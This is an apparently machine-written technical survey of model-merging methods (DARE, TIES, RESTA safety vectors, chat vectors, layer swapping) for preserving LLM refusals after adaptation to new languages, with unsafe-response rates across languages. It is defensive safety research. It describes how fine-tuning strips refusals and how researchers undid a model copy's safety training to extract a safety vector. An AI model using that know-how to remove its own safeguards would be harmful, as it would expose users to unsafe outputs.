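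A language expert made by continued pretraining could fail in the same way. Goddard and colleagues' medical merge is a milder example. On one set of medical questions, the DARE-TIES merge scored 27.6, compared with 36.7 for the linear merge and 35.5 for the chat model. This is one configuration, and the settings may have been poor, but for a heavily trained language expert it seems safer to apply DARE only to the safety vector or not at all.

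*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) describes a related method, DELLA, which chooses which changes to drop based partly on their size. This would help preserve refusals if they depend on the largest safety changes, an assumption that also underlies trimming in TIES.

### Searching for settings

Each method has at least one setting to choose, and published defaults come from experiments on other skills:

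| Method | Settings to search | Values in earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Safety share | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 |
| SLERP | $t$, or a list of values by depth | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 |
| TIES | Percentage kept $k$; scale $\lambda$ | $k$ = 20%, $\lambda$ = 1 by default; $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 1.8 |
| DARE | Drop rate $p$; scale $\lambda$ | $p$ from 0.1 to 0.99; $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 |

The first two rows are from Aakanksha and colleagues, the third from Yadav and colleagues and the last from Yu and colleagues. MergeKit replaces $k$ and $p$ with a setting called `density`, the fraction of changes to keep, so a drop rate of 0.9 is a density of 0.1. Because DARE is random, it makes sense to try several random seeds and record the chosen one.

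Combining methods can shift the best value of $\lambda$. In the first DARE draw above, none of the surviving changes overlap, so TIES has nothing to average and returns (1.6, 0.6, −0.8, 0.4) at $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 restores the changes to their original sizes. No method is a safe default. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) notes that linear averaging can beat DARE-TIES in some configurations.

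The search needs both a language test and a safety test, because language scores alone don't reward keeping any of the safety vector, and a search guided only by refusals may choose a model that writes poor Swahili or refuses everything.

A merge can also destroy one skill while barely affecting another. Yu and colleagues used TIES to merge an instruction-following model with a coding model. On a coding test, the first model scored 36.6 and the second 23.8, but the merged model scored zero. Its instruction-following score fell only from 67.2 to 63.6, so testing that skill alone would have missed the failure. A merge could also remove refusals without anyone noticing, unless they tested for them.

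A developer also can't assume that a larger safety share is always safer. Shin and Hwang tried safety shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in Bengali, blending only the modules in which neither expert's changes stood out. The Llama merge's unsafe-response rate fell from 24.8% to 22.3% and then to 21.0%. The Qwen merge's rate fell from 16.8% to 14.6%, then rose to 19.1%. Differences this small may be noise, but they are a reason to measure each setting.

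One reasonable procedure is to set a minimum language score and, among the merges that meet it, choose the one with the lowest unsafe-response rate in the target language. The chosen model then needs to be measured again on harmful prompts not used in the search, because with 125 candidates the lowest rate will probably be partly luck. *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tuning merge settings separately for each benchmark as essentially overfitting.

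## Adding a safety vector to a language-adapted model

Averaging two experts pays for safety with language ability, because their shares have to add up to 1. Adding a safety vector removes that constraint. The developer keeps the language expert's weights as they are and puts a scaled safety vector on top:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{lang}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

In the four-weight example from the previous section, the language changes are (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0.2) and the safety vector is (0.1, 0.3, −0.4, 0.05). Adding the safety vector at a scale γ of 0.5 gives (0.85, −0.35, −0.1, 0.225), and a scale of 1 gives (0.9, −0.2, −0.3, 0.25). The language changes are not scaled down, but the two sets of changes still have opposite signs on weight 2, which stays below its base value until γ passes 1.67. The sum can also end up farther from the shared base than either expert was,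 and a model moved far enough from it stops working.

### What the vector should contain

The easiest vector to get is the difference between a published chat model and its base model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) point out in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* that this difference doesn't isolate safety, because preference training such as DPO usually teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together.

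Whether this matters depends on which model the language expert was trained from. An expert trained from a raw model needs both, but adding the difference at full scale to one trained from the chat model would apply the same training twice.

Bhardwaj and colleagues needed a narrower vector because their experts came from a chat model. They copied the chat model, undid the copy's safety training while keeping most of its helpfulness, and subtracted the copy from the original to get a vector that is mostly safety.

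They describe what ordinary fine-tuning does to a chat model as

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Training adds the skill the developer wanted and subtracts some multiple λ of the safety vector $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. Adding the vector back at scale γ leaves a net safety change of $-(\lambda-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$, which is zero when γ equals λ.

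Nobody knows λ in advance. If the equation held exactly and the useful change were perpendicular to the safety vector, a projection would recover it:

$$\lambda = -\frac{(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{chat}})\cdot\delta_{\text{safe}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}\cdot\delta_{\text{safe}}}$$

For the four example weights, this comes to about 0.38. The assumption that all the damage lies along one direction is doubtful in a real model.

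### RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their method RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". To test it, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, separately on five harmless datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming tasks, and maths problems. The Chinese and Hindi sets had about 50,000 examples each, plus 50,000 in English. They fine-tuned on each dataset twice, once with LoRA and once updating all the weights, then added the safety vector at a scale of 0.5. In one variant they first applied DARE to the fine-tuning changes, with a drop rate of 0.3.

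Their main test, CatQA, has 550 harmful questions in 11 categories based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 served as the judge model. The chat model gave unsafe responses to 2.18% of the English questions before any fine-tuning. These are the rates afterwards, in percent, with and without the safety vector (DARE variant):

| Training data | LoRA | LoRA + vector | Full tuning | Full tuning + vector |
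|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.03 | 12.73 | 28.87 | 4.75 |
| Hindi | 21.16 | 4.57 | 8.04 | 1.27 |
| English | 33.21 | 12.27 | 33.98 | 10.17 |
| Code | 46.39 | 20.15 | 26.98 | 3.67 |
| Maths | 31.07 | 11.15 | 12.91 | 1.82 |
| Average | 33.57 | 12.17 | 22.16 | 4.34 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the safety vector. Adding the vector without DARE gives averages of 13.22% and 4.68%, while using DARE alone leaves them at 31.50% and 22.02%.

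The CatQA results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used some of CatQA's questions to build the vector. But the average rate of harmful responses also fell on three other sets of harmful English prompts, from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA and from 9.2% to below 2% with full fine-tuning.

Adding the safety vector reduced task performance only slightly. On a Chinese reasoning test, the LoRA model scored 65.0 before the addition and 64.2 after, compared with 61.4 for the original chat model. On a Hindi inference test, the Hindi model fell from 41.5 to 40.6, compared with 35.6 for the original. With full tuning, the Chinese score didn't change and the Hindi score fell by 0.2 points. In both tests the model only chooses among given answers, so clumsier writing wouldn't affect the scores. The study also did not measure over-refusal.

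The Hindi row is for a model trained on Hindi but tested on English questions, so it does not show that the model refuses in Hindi. CatQA exists only in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, so Bhardwaj and colleagues never tested their Hindi model on harmful Hindi questions.

They did test the Chinese-trained model in Chinese. Here are the unsafe-response rates of its LoRA version on all three editions of CatQA, this time without DARE:

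| Language of the questions | Original chat model | After Chinese training | With the safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.18% | 36.03% | 14.98% |
| Vietnamese | 10.20% | 53.36% | 25.27% |
| Chinese | 15.32% | 55.67% | 38.90% |

The vector removed 58% of the unsafe responses in English and 53% in Vietnamese, but only 30% in Chinese, the language the model had been adapted to. This is probably because an English-derived vector works less well on Chinese prompts, rather than because of the Chinese training. The English-trained model improved about as little on Chinese questions, where its unsafe response rate fell from 54.59% to 36.66%.

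Full tuning gave better results in Vietnamese, where the Chinese-trained model's rate fell from 39.82% to 21.81%. The paper also reports a fall from 49.36% to 25.27% in Chinese, but the 25.27% and the adjacent figure for the English-trained model match the Vietnamese LoRA results to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the LoRA result is the only dependable measurement of RESTA in a model's own target language.

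### Later tests in more languages

In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) tried RESTA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct in 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They report only approximate ranges for groups of languages. In the high-resource group, RESTA lowered Llama's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail from 30–40% to 30–35%, and Qwen's from 28–30% to 20–25%. The other groups followed similar trends.

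This effect is much weaker than in the original paper, but the test was different. The two models had not gone through extra language training, so they had not lost any safety for the vector to restore. RESTA was also a baseline here, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method.

Their own method also does arithmetic on weights. They subtract a "harm vector", which is equivalent to adding a safety vector, but only in the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention module) that matter most for a given language. This changes about 3% of the weights. A version with one set of heads for all languages gave these results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

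| MultiJail prompts in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43% | 26% |
| Hindi | 54% | 22% |
| Tamil | 52% | 22% |
| Bengali | 34% | 32% |

The Hindi measurement is encouraging, but on a second set of prompts the Hindi rate stayed at 17%, and a smaller model, Phi-3.5, got worse in Thai, from 5% to 16%. The exact figures also need some caution, because the paper's text describes starting rates in low-resource languages as often above 60%, while its table of MultiJail results has none above 52%.

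Another weight-editing method produced similarly uneven results. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) counts unsafe responses from Llama-3.2-1B to 313 harmful prompts per language. The method reduced the count from 31 to 4 in Vietnamese and from 104 to 38 in Indonesian, but only from 179 to 144 in Bengali. In Hebrew, the count rose from 109 to 115.

Experiments with refusal directions suggest why some languages respond so much less. Researchers can add a refusal direction to the hidden states while the model is running, without changing any weights. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that adding the English direction to Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model reduced compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most of the languages tested, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced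 Languages?* reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian but was much less effective in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model had initially complied with 88% and 92% of harmful prompts. The paper's explanation is that the model represents these languages too differently from English.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) wrote such a direction permanently into the weights. A direction taken from English prompts substantially improved refusals in Arabic in every model tested, and an Arabic one did the same for English. But these models were presumably far better at Arabic than Qwen2.5 is at Bashkir.

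An English safety vector probably has the same limit. Language training might raise that limit by bringing the model's representation of Bashkir closer to its representation of English, or lower it by moving hidden states away from those the vector was fitted to. The experiments above don't show which happens, because they used models without extra language training. Shin and Hwang did add task vectors to language experts, as a baseline for their choice of layers and modules.

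### The chat vector

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, add the whole difference between a chat model and its raw version, helpfulness included. They took the raw Llama-2-13B, continued its pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and computed

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{lang}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{raw}})$$

This way, the Chinese model gets Meta's chat and safety training without anyone collecting preference data in Chinese. The method is attractive for languages that have plenty of plain text but few examples of good and bad replies.

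Unlike most of the RESTA results, these safety tests were in the target language. Huang and colleagues took 200 Chinese prompts from each of seven scenarios, including insults, crime and privacy, and had GPT-3.5 judge the replies. The first column of figures below averages the seven unsafe-response rates:

| Model | All scenarios | Insults | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model, Chinese pretraining and instructions | 21.4% | 66.0% | 37.5% |
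| The same plus the chat vector | 3.4% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Raw model, Chinese pretraining only, plus the chat vector | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Chat model, Chinese pretraining and instructions | 7.9% | 13.0% | 14.5% |

The second and fourth rows use the same Chinese training and the same Llama-2 chat training, in a different order. Adding the chat training last left less than half as many unsafe responses as starting from the chat model, whose safety the Chinese training then weakened. This result covers only one model and one language, but it is a good reason to start continued pretraining from the base model if the developer has published both the base and chat versions.

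They also measured toxicity by translating the beginnings of English web texts into Chinese and having the models continue them. They scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API, which rates offensiveness from 0 to 1. The average was 0.16 after Chinese pretraining, 0.07 once the vector was added, and 0.11 for Llama-2-Chat with the same pretraining. Most of these texts are not requests, so the lower scores show a tendency towards milder language more than an ability to refuse.

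Adding the chat vector also made a Korean model based on Llama-2-7B better at following instructions. It scored 6.08 out of 10, compared with 4.15 for a version fine-tuned on Korean instructions. Huang and colleagues did not test its safety. For a Chinese model based on Mistral, which had a different vocabulary, they left out the embedding and output tables and halved the vector.

### Adding the language to an instructed model

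It is also possible to start at the other end and add a language vector to a chat model. If both vectors use the same raw model and a scale of 1, the result is identical:

$$\theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{lang}} - \theta_{\text{raw}}) = \theta_{\text{lang}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{raw}})$$

The two routes differ only in which vector the developer scales. Scaling down the chat vector weakens the chat and safety training, while scaling down the language vector protects that training but weakens the model's ability in the language.

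In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) added a language vector to a chat model because the vector can be reused. A group that has trained a raw model on Basque once can add the same vector to every new chat model built on that raw model, instead of repeating the training. The researchers trained raw versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, with about 3.5 billion tokens of each language and 0.3 billion of English. They merged each language expert with the matching instructed model, using several methods.

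The table gives averages over the four languages, testing each merged model in its own language. The first column of scores covers knowledge, reasoning and language questions, and the second covers instruction-following:

| Model | Benchmarks | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.8 | 53.7 |
| Averaged with the language expert | 63.8 | 46.2 |
| With the language vector added | 63.6 | 45.6 |
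| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 71.3 |
| Averaged with the language expert | 60.8 | 58.2 |
| With the language vector added | 58.7 | 72.7 |

For Llama, both methods raised benchmark scores by about four points and lowered instruction-following by about eight. For Qwen, addition preserved instruction-following, while averaging lowered it by 13 points. Valero and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every model and language.

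Llama was already good at Spanish. Averaging in the Spanish expert improved the benchmark score by less than a point and lowered instruction-following by nearly 14 points. So a language vector can damage chat behaviour even when it adds almost no language ability.

None of the benchmarks measured refusals. The closest evidence on whether chat training survives comes from the instruction-following test, which checks whether replies meet formal requirements, such as including a given keyword or avoiding commas. A model could lose either this ability or its tendency to refuse harmful requests while keeping the other. Anyone using these merges would need to test safety separately.

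Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, scale both vectors separately. With $E$ for the language expert, which they trained on both plain text and instructions, their merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{raw}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{raw}}) + \beta\,(E - \theta_{\text{raw}})$$

Zamir and colleagues used Google's Gemma-3 to build models for Māori and Chichewa, which is spoken in Malawi. The 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model averaged 50.9 on tests of knowledge, reasoning and translation, compared with 36.9 for Google's chat version. The researchers present the formula as a way to preserve the chat model's safety behaviour without further training, but none of the benchmarks behind these averages tests refusals.

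### Choosing the scale

Huang and colleagues' experiments with Chinese-LLaMA-13B, a model that others had adapted to Chinese, show how much depends on the scale. The unsafe-response rates are again averages over the seven scenarios, and the last column gives the share of replies to those prompts that were in Chinese:

| Language training | Scale of chat vector | Unsafe responses | Replies in Chinese |
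|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5 | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Pretraining and instructions | 0 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Pretraining and instructions | 0.5 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pretraining and instructions | 1 | 0.6% | 48.1% |

At full scale, the model with only Chinese pretraining looked very safe, but it gave nearly four out of five of its answers in another language, mostly English, which the judge didn't penalise. At half scale, it answered in Chinese but was unsafe over 20 times as often as at full scale. Neither setting is usable, and the researchers didn't report any in between.

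Chinese instruction training made it much easier to choose a scale for the chat vector. The instruction-trained model could already hold a conversation in Chinese, so half of the chat vector was enough to make it safer without changing the language of its replies. In Huang and colleagues' own Llama-2 model, instruction training also raised the share of Chinese replies from 62.6% to 100% when the full chat vector was added. A few thousand instructions in the target language might help more than a long search for the right scale, though Huang and colleagues used about 80,000.

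RESTA used a fixed scale of 0.5, which worked acceptably for all five kinds of training. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the scale for the Chinese-trained model, Chinese task performance stayed close to its original level up to a scale of 1, while safety on English CatQA kept improving until it matched the original chat model. A scale of 0.5 therefore seems to have been too low for that model. They don't show how the scale affected safety on Chinese questions, where there was more safety left to recover.

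Valero and colleagues found that scaling language vectors by 0.5 to just under 1 usually worked well. Larger scales reduced instruction-following, and the Llama models collapsed at around 1.5 with plain addition. The decline was much smoother with linear averaging.

These numbers don't carry over directly to another vector, because the effect of a scale depends on the vector's length. If one safety expert has moved twice as far from the base as another in the same direction, its vector scaled by 0.5 equals the other's scaled by 1. Dividing the length of the scaled vector by the length of the base weights, as in the checks before merging, gives a fairer comparison between experts.

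A sensible search for the scale would start near 1 when adding a whole chat vector to an expert from a raw model, and near 0.5 when adding a narrow safety vector to an expert from a chat model, then try values above and below. At each scale, the developer should record the unsafe-response rate in the target language, the share of replies in that language, and the share of harmless prompts refused. Neither Huang's group nor Bhardwaj's measured over-refusal, so we don't know how much of it their larger scales caused.

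## Swapping fixed blocks of layers between two models

Averaging and addition both combine the two experts' changes at every weight, so a language change can cancel a safety change. Layer swapping avoids this by taking each layer whole from one expert. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) developed the method for mathematics in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They mention safety only as one of several skills that might combine with a language in the same way. But maths, like safety, has plenty of English training data and almost none in the target language.

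### The algorithm

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. The maths experts learned from English word problems. The language experts learned from instructions in the target language, such as translation and question answering, but no maths. The merged model takes its bottom layers (nearest the input) and top layers (nearest the output) from a language expert, and its middle layers from a maths expert. Where the blocks meet, a few layers can be averages of the two experts, and the researchers call these layers transition zones.

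Number the layers from 0 to $L-1$. Let $b$ and $u$ be the numbers of bottom and top layers to take from the language expert, and $t_b$ and $t_u$ the numbers of layers in the lower and upper transition zones. Then layer $l$ of the merged model is

$$\theta^{(l)}_{\text{merged}} = \begin{cases} \theta^{(l)}_{\text{lang}} & \text{if } l < b \text{ or } l \ge L-u \\[4pt] \theta^{(l)}_{\text{task}} & \text{if } b+t_b \le l < L-u-t_u \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha_{\text{task}}\,\theta^{(l)}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_{\text{lang}}\,\theta^{(l)}_{\text{lang}}}{\alpha_{\text{task}}+\alpha_{\text{lang}}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

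where the two factors $\alpha$ set each expert's share in the transition zones. The published pseudocode joins the two halves of the second condition with "or" where it needs "and". Followed literally, it would never average a layer, so anyone copying it should correct that line.

With 32 layers, $b=5$, $u=2$ and one transition layer on each side, layers 0–4 and 30–31 come from the language expert, layers 6–28 from the maths expert, and layers 5 and 29 are averages. Several settings worked about equally well:

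| Setting | Values that worked for 32 layers |
|---|---|
| Bottom layers from the language expert | 3, 4 or 5 (default 5) |
| Top layers from the language expert | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Layers in each transition zone | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Shares in the transition zones | Equal (default), or adjusted for the size of each expert's changes |
| Embedding and output tables | Average of the two experts |

Averaging the embedding and output tables worked better than taking them from the language expert. Averaging is possible only if both experts kept the original vocabulary.

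The transition zones made no measurable difference. Bandarkar and colleagues think this is because their experts' weights had barely diverged, and they expect the zones to matter after heavier training. They used very small learning rates, between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. They did not test experts made by continued pretraining on billions of tokens, which are a much harder case.

### Why the middle comes from the task expert

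The first reason is where training changed the weights. For each weight matrix, the researchers computed the average absolute change in every row and counted the rows where it exceeded a small threshold. In the language experts, the attention modules changed most, especially in the first and last couple of layers, and the feed-forward modules hardly changed until the last few layers. In the maths experts, the first 16 layers stayed almost the same, while both the attention and feed-forward modules changed in the second half of the layers.

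This doesn't quite show that maths ability is in the middle layers. In one maths expert, 84% of the rows in one attention matrix of the last layer passed the threshold, compared with less than 0.1% in layer 13. If we looked only at the size of the changes, the last layers would look essential to maths.

When Bandarkar and colleagues reset the first five and last two layers of their maths experts to the original weights, the experts kept their improved maths scores. This is better evidence than the map of weight changes because it tests what the layers contribute. It also shows that a large change in weights can be unimportant. The researchers suggest that weights near the output may change more simply because of their position.

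Resetting whole layers also worked better than selecting rows by how much they had changed. With row selection, the researchers had to keep the changes to more than 70–80% of the parameters to preserve the gain in maths, which left too much overlap with the language expert. The models in Yadav and colleagues' trimming tests needed far fewer of their changes.

The third reason is a hypothesis about how models trained mostly on English process other languages. Under this hypothesis, the bottom layers convert the input into a shared internal form close to English, the middle layers work on that form, and the top layers convert the result back. If so, middle layers that learned maths from English problems should also work on Swahili problems, provided the outer layers handle Swahili well.

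Much of the support comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The paper used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the hidden state from an intermediate layer to see which word the model would produce at that point. In one test, the task was to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the right Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, with a steep rise over the last five layers.

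Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates its input into English and then works from the translation. They tested only single words in Chinese, German, French and Russian, so their findings may not hold for a whole request in Swahili.

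### The maths results

Bandarkar and colleagues selected three maths experts and three language experts for each of Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Japanese. Pairing every language expert with every maths expert gave nine merged models per language. The test was MGSM, a set of school maths problems that exists in all four languages. These are average scores, as percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali | Japanese |
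|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| Language experts | 24.7 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Maths experts | 29.5 | 20.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 |
| Plain averaging, best settings | 29.3 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Layer swapping, default settings | 32.4 | 22.7 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Layer swapping, best settings | 32.8 | 23.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 |

Layer swapping succeeded most clearly in Swahili. The Swahili experts were no better at maths than the original model, yet putting their outer layers into the maths experts raised the average score from 29.5 to 32.4. In both Swahili and Telugu, each of the nine default merges beat both experts it came from.

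In Japanese, however, the default swap scored 4.2 points below the maths experts alone. In Bengali it scored 1.2 points below them, and only swaps with the best settings scored slightly higher. Those settings probably look a little better than they are, because the researchers chose them by their scores on the same test.

Bandarkar and colleagues point out that their Japanese experts had hardly improved at Japanese, so the experts' layers had little to add. They also suspect that swapping helps most in lower-resource languages, because English maths training carries over to higher-resource ones on its own. Telugu fits this second explanation less well, because English maths training alone raised its score by eight points, even though it is the weakest of the four languages in the original model. The researchers agree that four languages are too few to settle the question.

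The best number of layers also varied by language. Telugu did better with more layers from the language expert, while Japanese did better with close to the minimum. A developer adding a new language would need to try several settings, but this takes little compute because it requires no retraining.

Swapping preserved the maths experts' English skill better than the other merges did. In the Swahili experiments, the maths experts averaged 66.2 in English, the default swaps 64.7, plain averages 62.0 and TIES merges 60.1.

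One merged model can also serve several languages. The researchers averaged all 12 language experts, averaged the three maths experts, and swapped layers between the two averaged models. The merged model scored 29.6 in Swahili, 21.2 in Telugu, 36.0 in Bengali and 41.6 in Japanese. Only the Japanese score was higher than the average for separate merges, but one model is easier to maintain than four.

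### Training every layer and then discarding some

Training every layer of the maths expert seems wasteful if the merged model will use only the middle ones. It might also be harmful, since the middle layers could come to depend on changes to the other layers that the swap discards. Bandarkar and Peng (2025) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Aya Expanse, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

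They compared four ways of combining English maths data with general data in the target language:

- Data mixing trains all of one model's weights on both datasets together.
- Simultaneous tuning trains one model on alternating batches. Maths batches update only the layers assigned to maths, and language batches update only the rest.
- Partial tuning and swapping trains two experts, each only in the layers it will contribute, and then combines them.
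- Full tuning and swapping trains all the layers of both experts and then combines them, as in the original method.

The researchers tried three divisions of the weights. Two gave the language either the first six and last two layers or the first eight and last four. The third gave it every attention module, plus the feed-forward modules in the first six and last two layers. They generally reported the best of the three. These are average MGSM scores over the four models and three languages:

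| Method | All weights trainable, or full matrices in the assigned part | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Data mixing | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| Partial tuning and swapping | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| Simultaneous tuning | 21.0 | 20.4 |
| Full tuning and swapping | 21.5 | 20.8 |

Full tuning followed by swapping performed best in both columns. This surprised Bandarkar and Peng, who had expected simultaneous tuning to do better because the two sets of layers could adjust to each other during training.

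To find out why, they looked at English maths alone. They either froze the language layers before training the maths experts, or trained every layer and reset the language layers afterwards. Resetting gave scores of 79.8 to 80.0, depending on how the layers were divided, compared with 79.4 to 79.8 for freezing. They attribute this to the extra trainable weights, which give training more directions to move in and so help it find better values for the weights that are kept. They also cite evidence that changes to individual layers combine almost linearly, which would explain why layers from separate experts work together.

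The ranking is more persuasive than the explanation, which rests on a difference of only a few tenths of a point in English. Under one of the three divisions, there was no difference. The gains in the target languages are also small. In Telugu, full tuning and swapping raised the average share of problems solved from 7.9% to 9.2%. Bandarkar and Peng acknowledge that their starting models had already been trained extensively on maths, which left little room for improvement.

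They also checked which experts made good merges. For language experts, scores on general comprehension tests predicted the merged model's performance better than maths scores in the target language did. For maths experts, the English maths score was the better predictor. The equivalent for safety would be to choose the safety expert by its English refusals, but these may not be a reliable guide, since Shin and Hwang's Qwen3-8B expert refused almost everything in English and very little in Swahili.

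### What refusals would require

To use the method for safety, a developer replaces the maths expert with a safety expert. If the language and safety experts both come from a chat model, swapping out the language expert's middle layers also removes any damage that language training did to refusals there. As with averaging, running the same merge with the untouched base model in place of the safety expert would show how much the safety expert adds.

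The method can transfer new refusals only if the useful changes from safety training are in the middle layers, because the swap discards changes to the other layers. The useful changes also have to respond to the meaning of a request rather than its English wording, because in the merged model they act on hidden states that the language expert's bottom layers computed from a Swahili prompt.

Maths is an easier test than refusal in one respect, because MGSM checks only the final number, which is the same in every language. A refusal depends on the first few words of the reply, and the top layers, which are closest to those words, may come from a language expert that was trained on thousands of answers and no refusals. One of the settings that worked for maths took no top layers from the language expert. This would avoid the risk but might reduce fluency.

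### Evidence for safety layers

The best evidence on the first condition is from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the hidden states that harmless and harmful prompts produced at the last token in four chat models. In the first few layers, the states for a harmless and a harmful prompt were about as similar as those for two harmless prompts. In later layers, the states for harmful prompts diverged from those for harmless ones, and the gap widened before levelling off. Three of the models also had published base versions, and none of these showed a gap, so the separation seems to come from chat and safety training.

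The gap gave only a rough location. To find the boundaries, the researchers multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant, such as 1.15, and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model then refused. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refused 169. Scaling up layers 9–14 raised refusals to 237, and extending the range down to layer 6 raised them to 297. Adding layer 5 reduced them to 189, so the researchers set the lower boundary at layer 6.

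They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples, with different layers frozen, and measured the share of 520 harmful prompts that it was willing to answer:

| Model and its safety layers | Before tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–12 of 0–31 | 5.77% | 44.42% | 9.62% | 59.42% | 37.31% |
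| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6–14 of 0–31 | 1.35% | 10.58% | 2.88% | 33.65% | 13.65% |
| Gemma-2B, 6–11 of 0–17 | 3.27% | 18.27% | 5.58% | 19.42% | 19.81% |
| Phi-3-mini, 11–15 of 0–31 | 0.77% | 40.00% | 7.12% | 34.04% | 35.12% |

Freezing the safety layers preserved most of the refusals in all four models and had little effect on what the models learned from the new data. Freezing the earlier or later layers did not preserve most of the refusals, even though the later block in Llama-3 was more than twice as large as the safety block. Training fewer weights therefore does not fully explain the result.

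This is encouraging for the fixed swap, but the margin is narrow. The safety layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct start at layer 6. Taking the first five layers from the language expert leaves the safety layers intact, but taking the first eight, as in one of Bandarkar and Peng's divisions, would replace two of them. The safety layers could start at a different point in another model.

There are also reasons to doubt that safety has such a definite location. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Zhao and colleagues (2024) identified entirely different safety layers in Llama-2-Chat by removing layers and measuring the loss of safety. Also, protecting the layers that preserve a model's refusals may not mean that moving them will make another model refuse. When Li and colleagues moved the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the raw Llama-3-8B, the model wrote better but still didn't refuse. They also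 moved the first half, which contains the safety layers, but reported only the quality of the text. They didn't report whether the model began to refuse, which would have been far more informative about swapping.

The second condition has less support. Li and colleagues examined which words the models attended to in a few English questions. Before the safety layers, the models attended mainly to function words such as "how" and "the". Within the safety layers, attention shifted gradually towards the words that carry the meaning, and after those layers it settled on those words alone. If the safety layers still rely partly on grammar, some of what they detect may be specific to English.

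The English-like middle layers are less reassuring than they seem, because the model may recognize a harmful request before reaching them. In the 32-layer Llama-2 model, Wendler and colleagues could read English words from the hidden states only from about layer 16, while Li and colleagues place the safety layers of its chat version at 6–14. The earlier layers could still share a representation across languages, since the logit lens shows what the model is about to write, not everything its hidden states encode. But Oppong and colleagues found little overlap between refusal directions in English and in African languages, which suggests that any sharing is limited.

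Li and colleagues located the layers that existing refusals depend on, but further safety training may change other layers. To test the first condition, a developer can repeat the experiment that led to layer swapping by resetting the safety expert's first five and last two layers to the base weights and checking whether it still refuses harmful English requests. If it no longer refuses, a swap with those settings is unlikely to work in Swahili. If it still refuses, the developer also has to test the second condition with harmful prompts in Swahili. Bandarkar's group never ran that test, but Shin and Hwang later did.

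## Choosing layers and modules by how much safety training changed them

A fixed swap uses the same boundaries for every language, although Bandarkar and colleagues found that the best boundaries for maths differed between Telugu and Japanese. Shin and Hwang instead choose the boundaries by measuring where safety training and language training changed the model's weights most. They take each part of the model from the expert whose changes were more concentrated there. They compared this method with a fixed swap and other merging methods on harmful prompts in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

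### From weight changes to a choice

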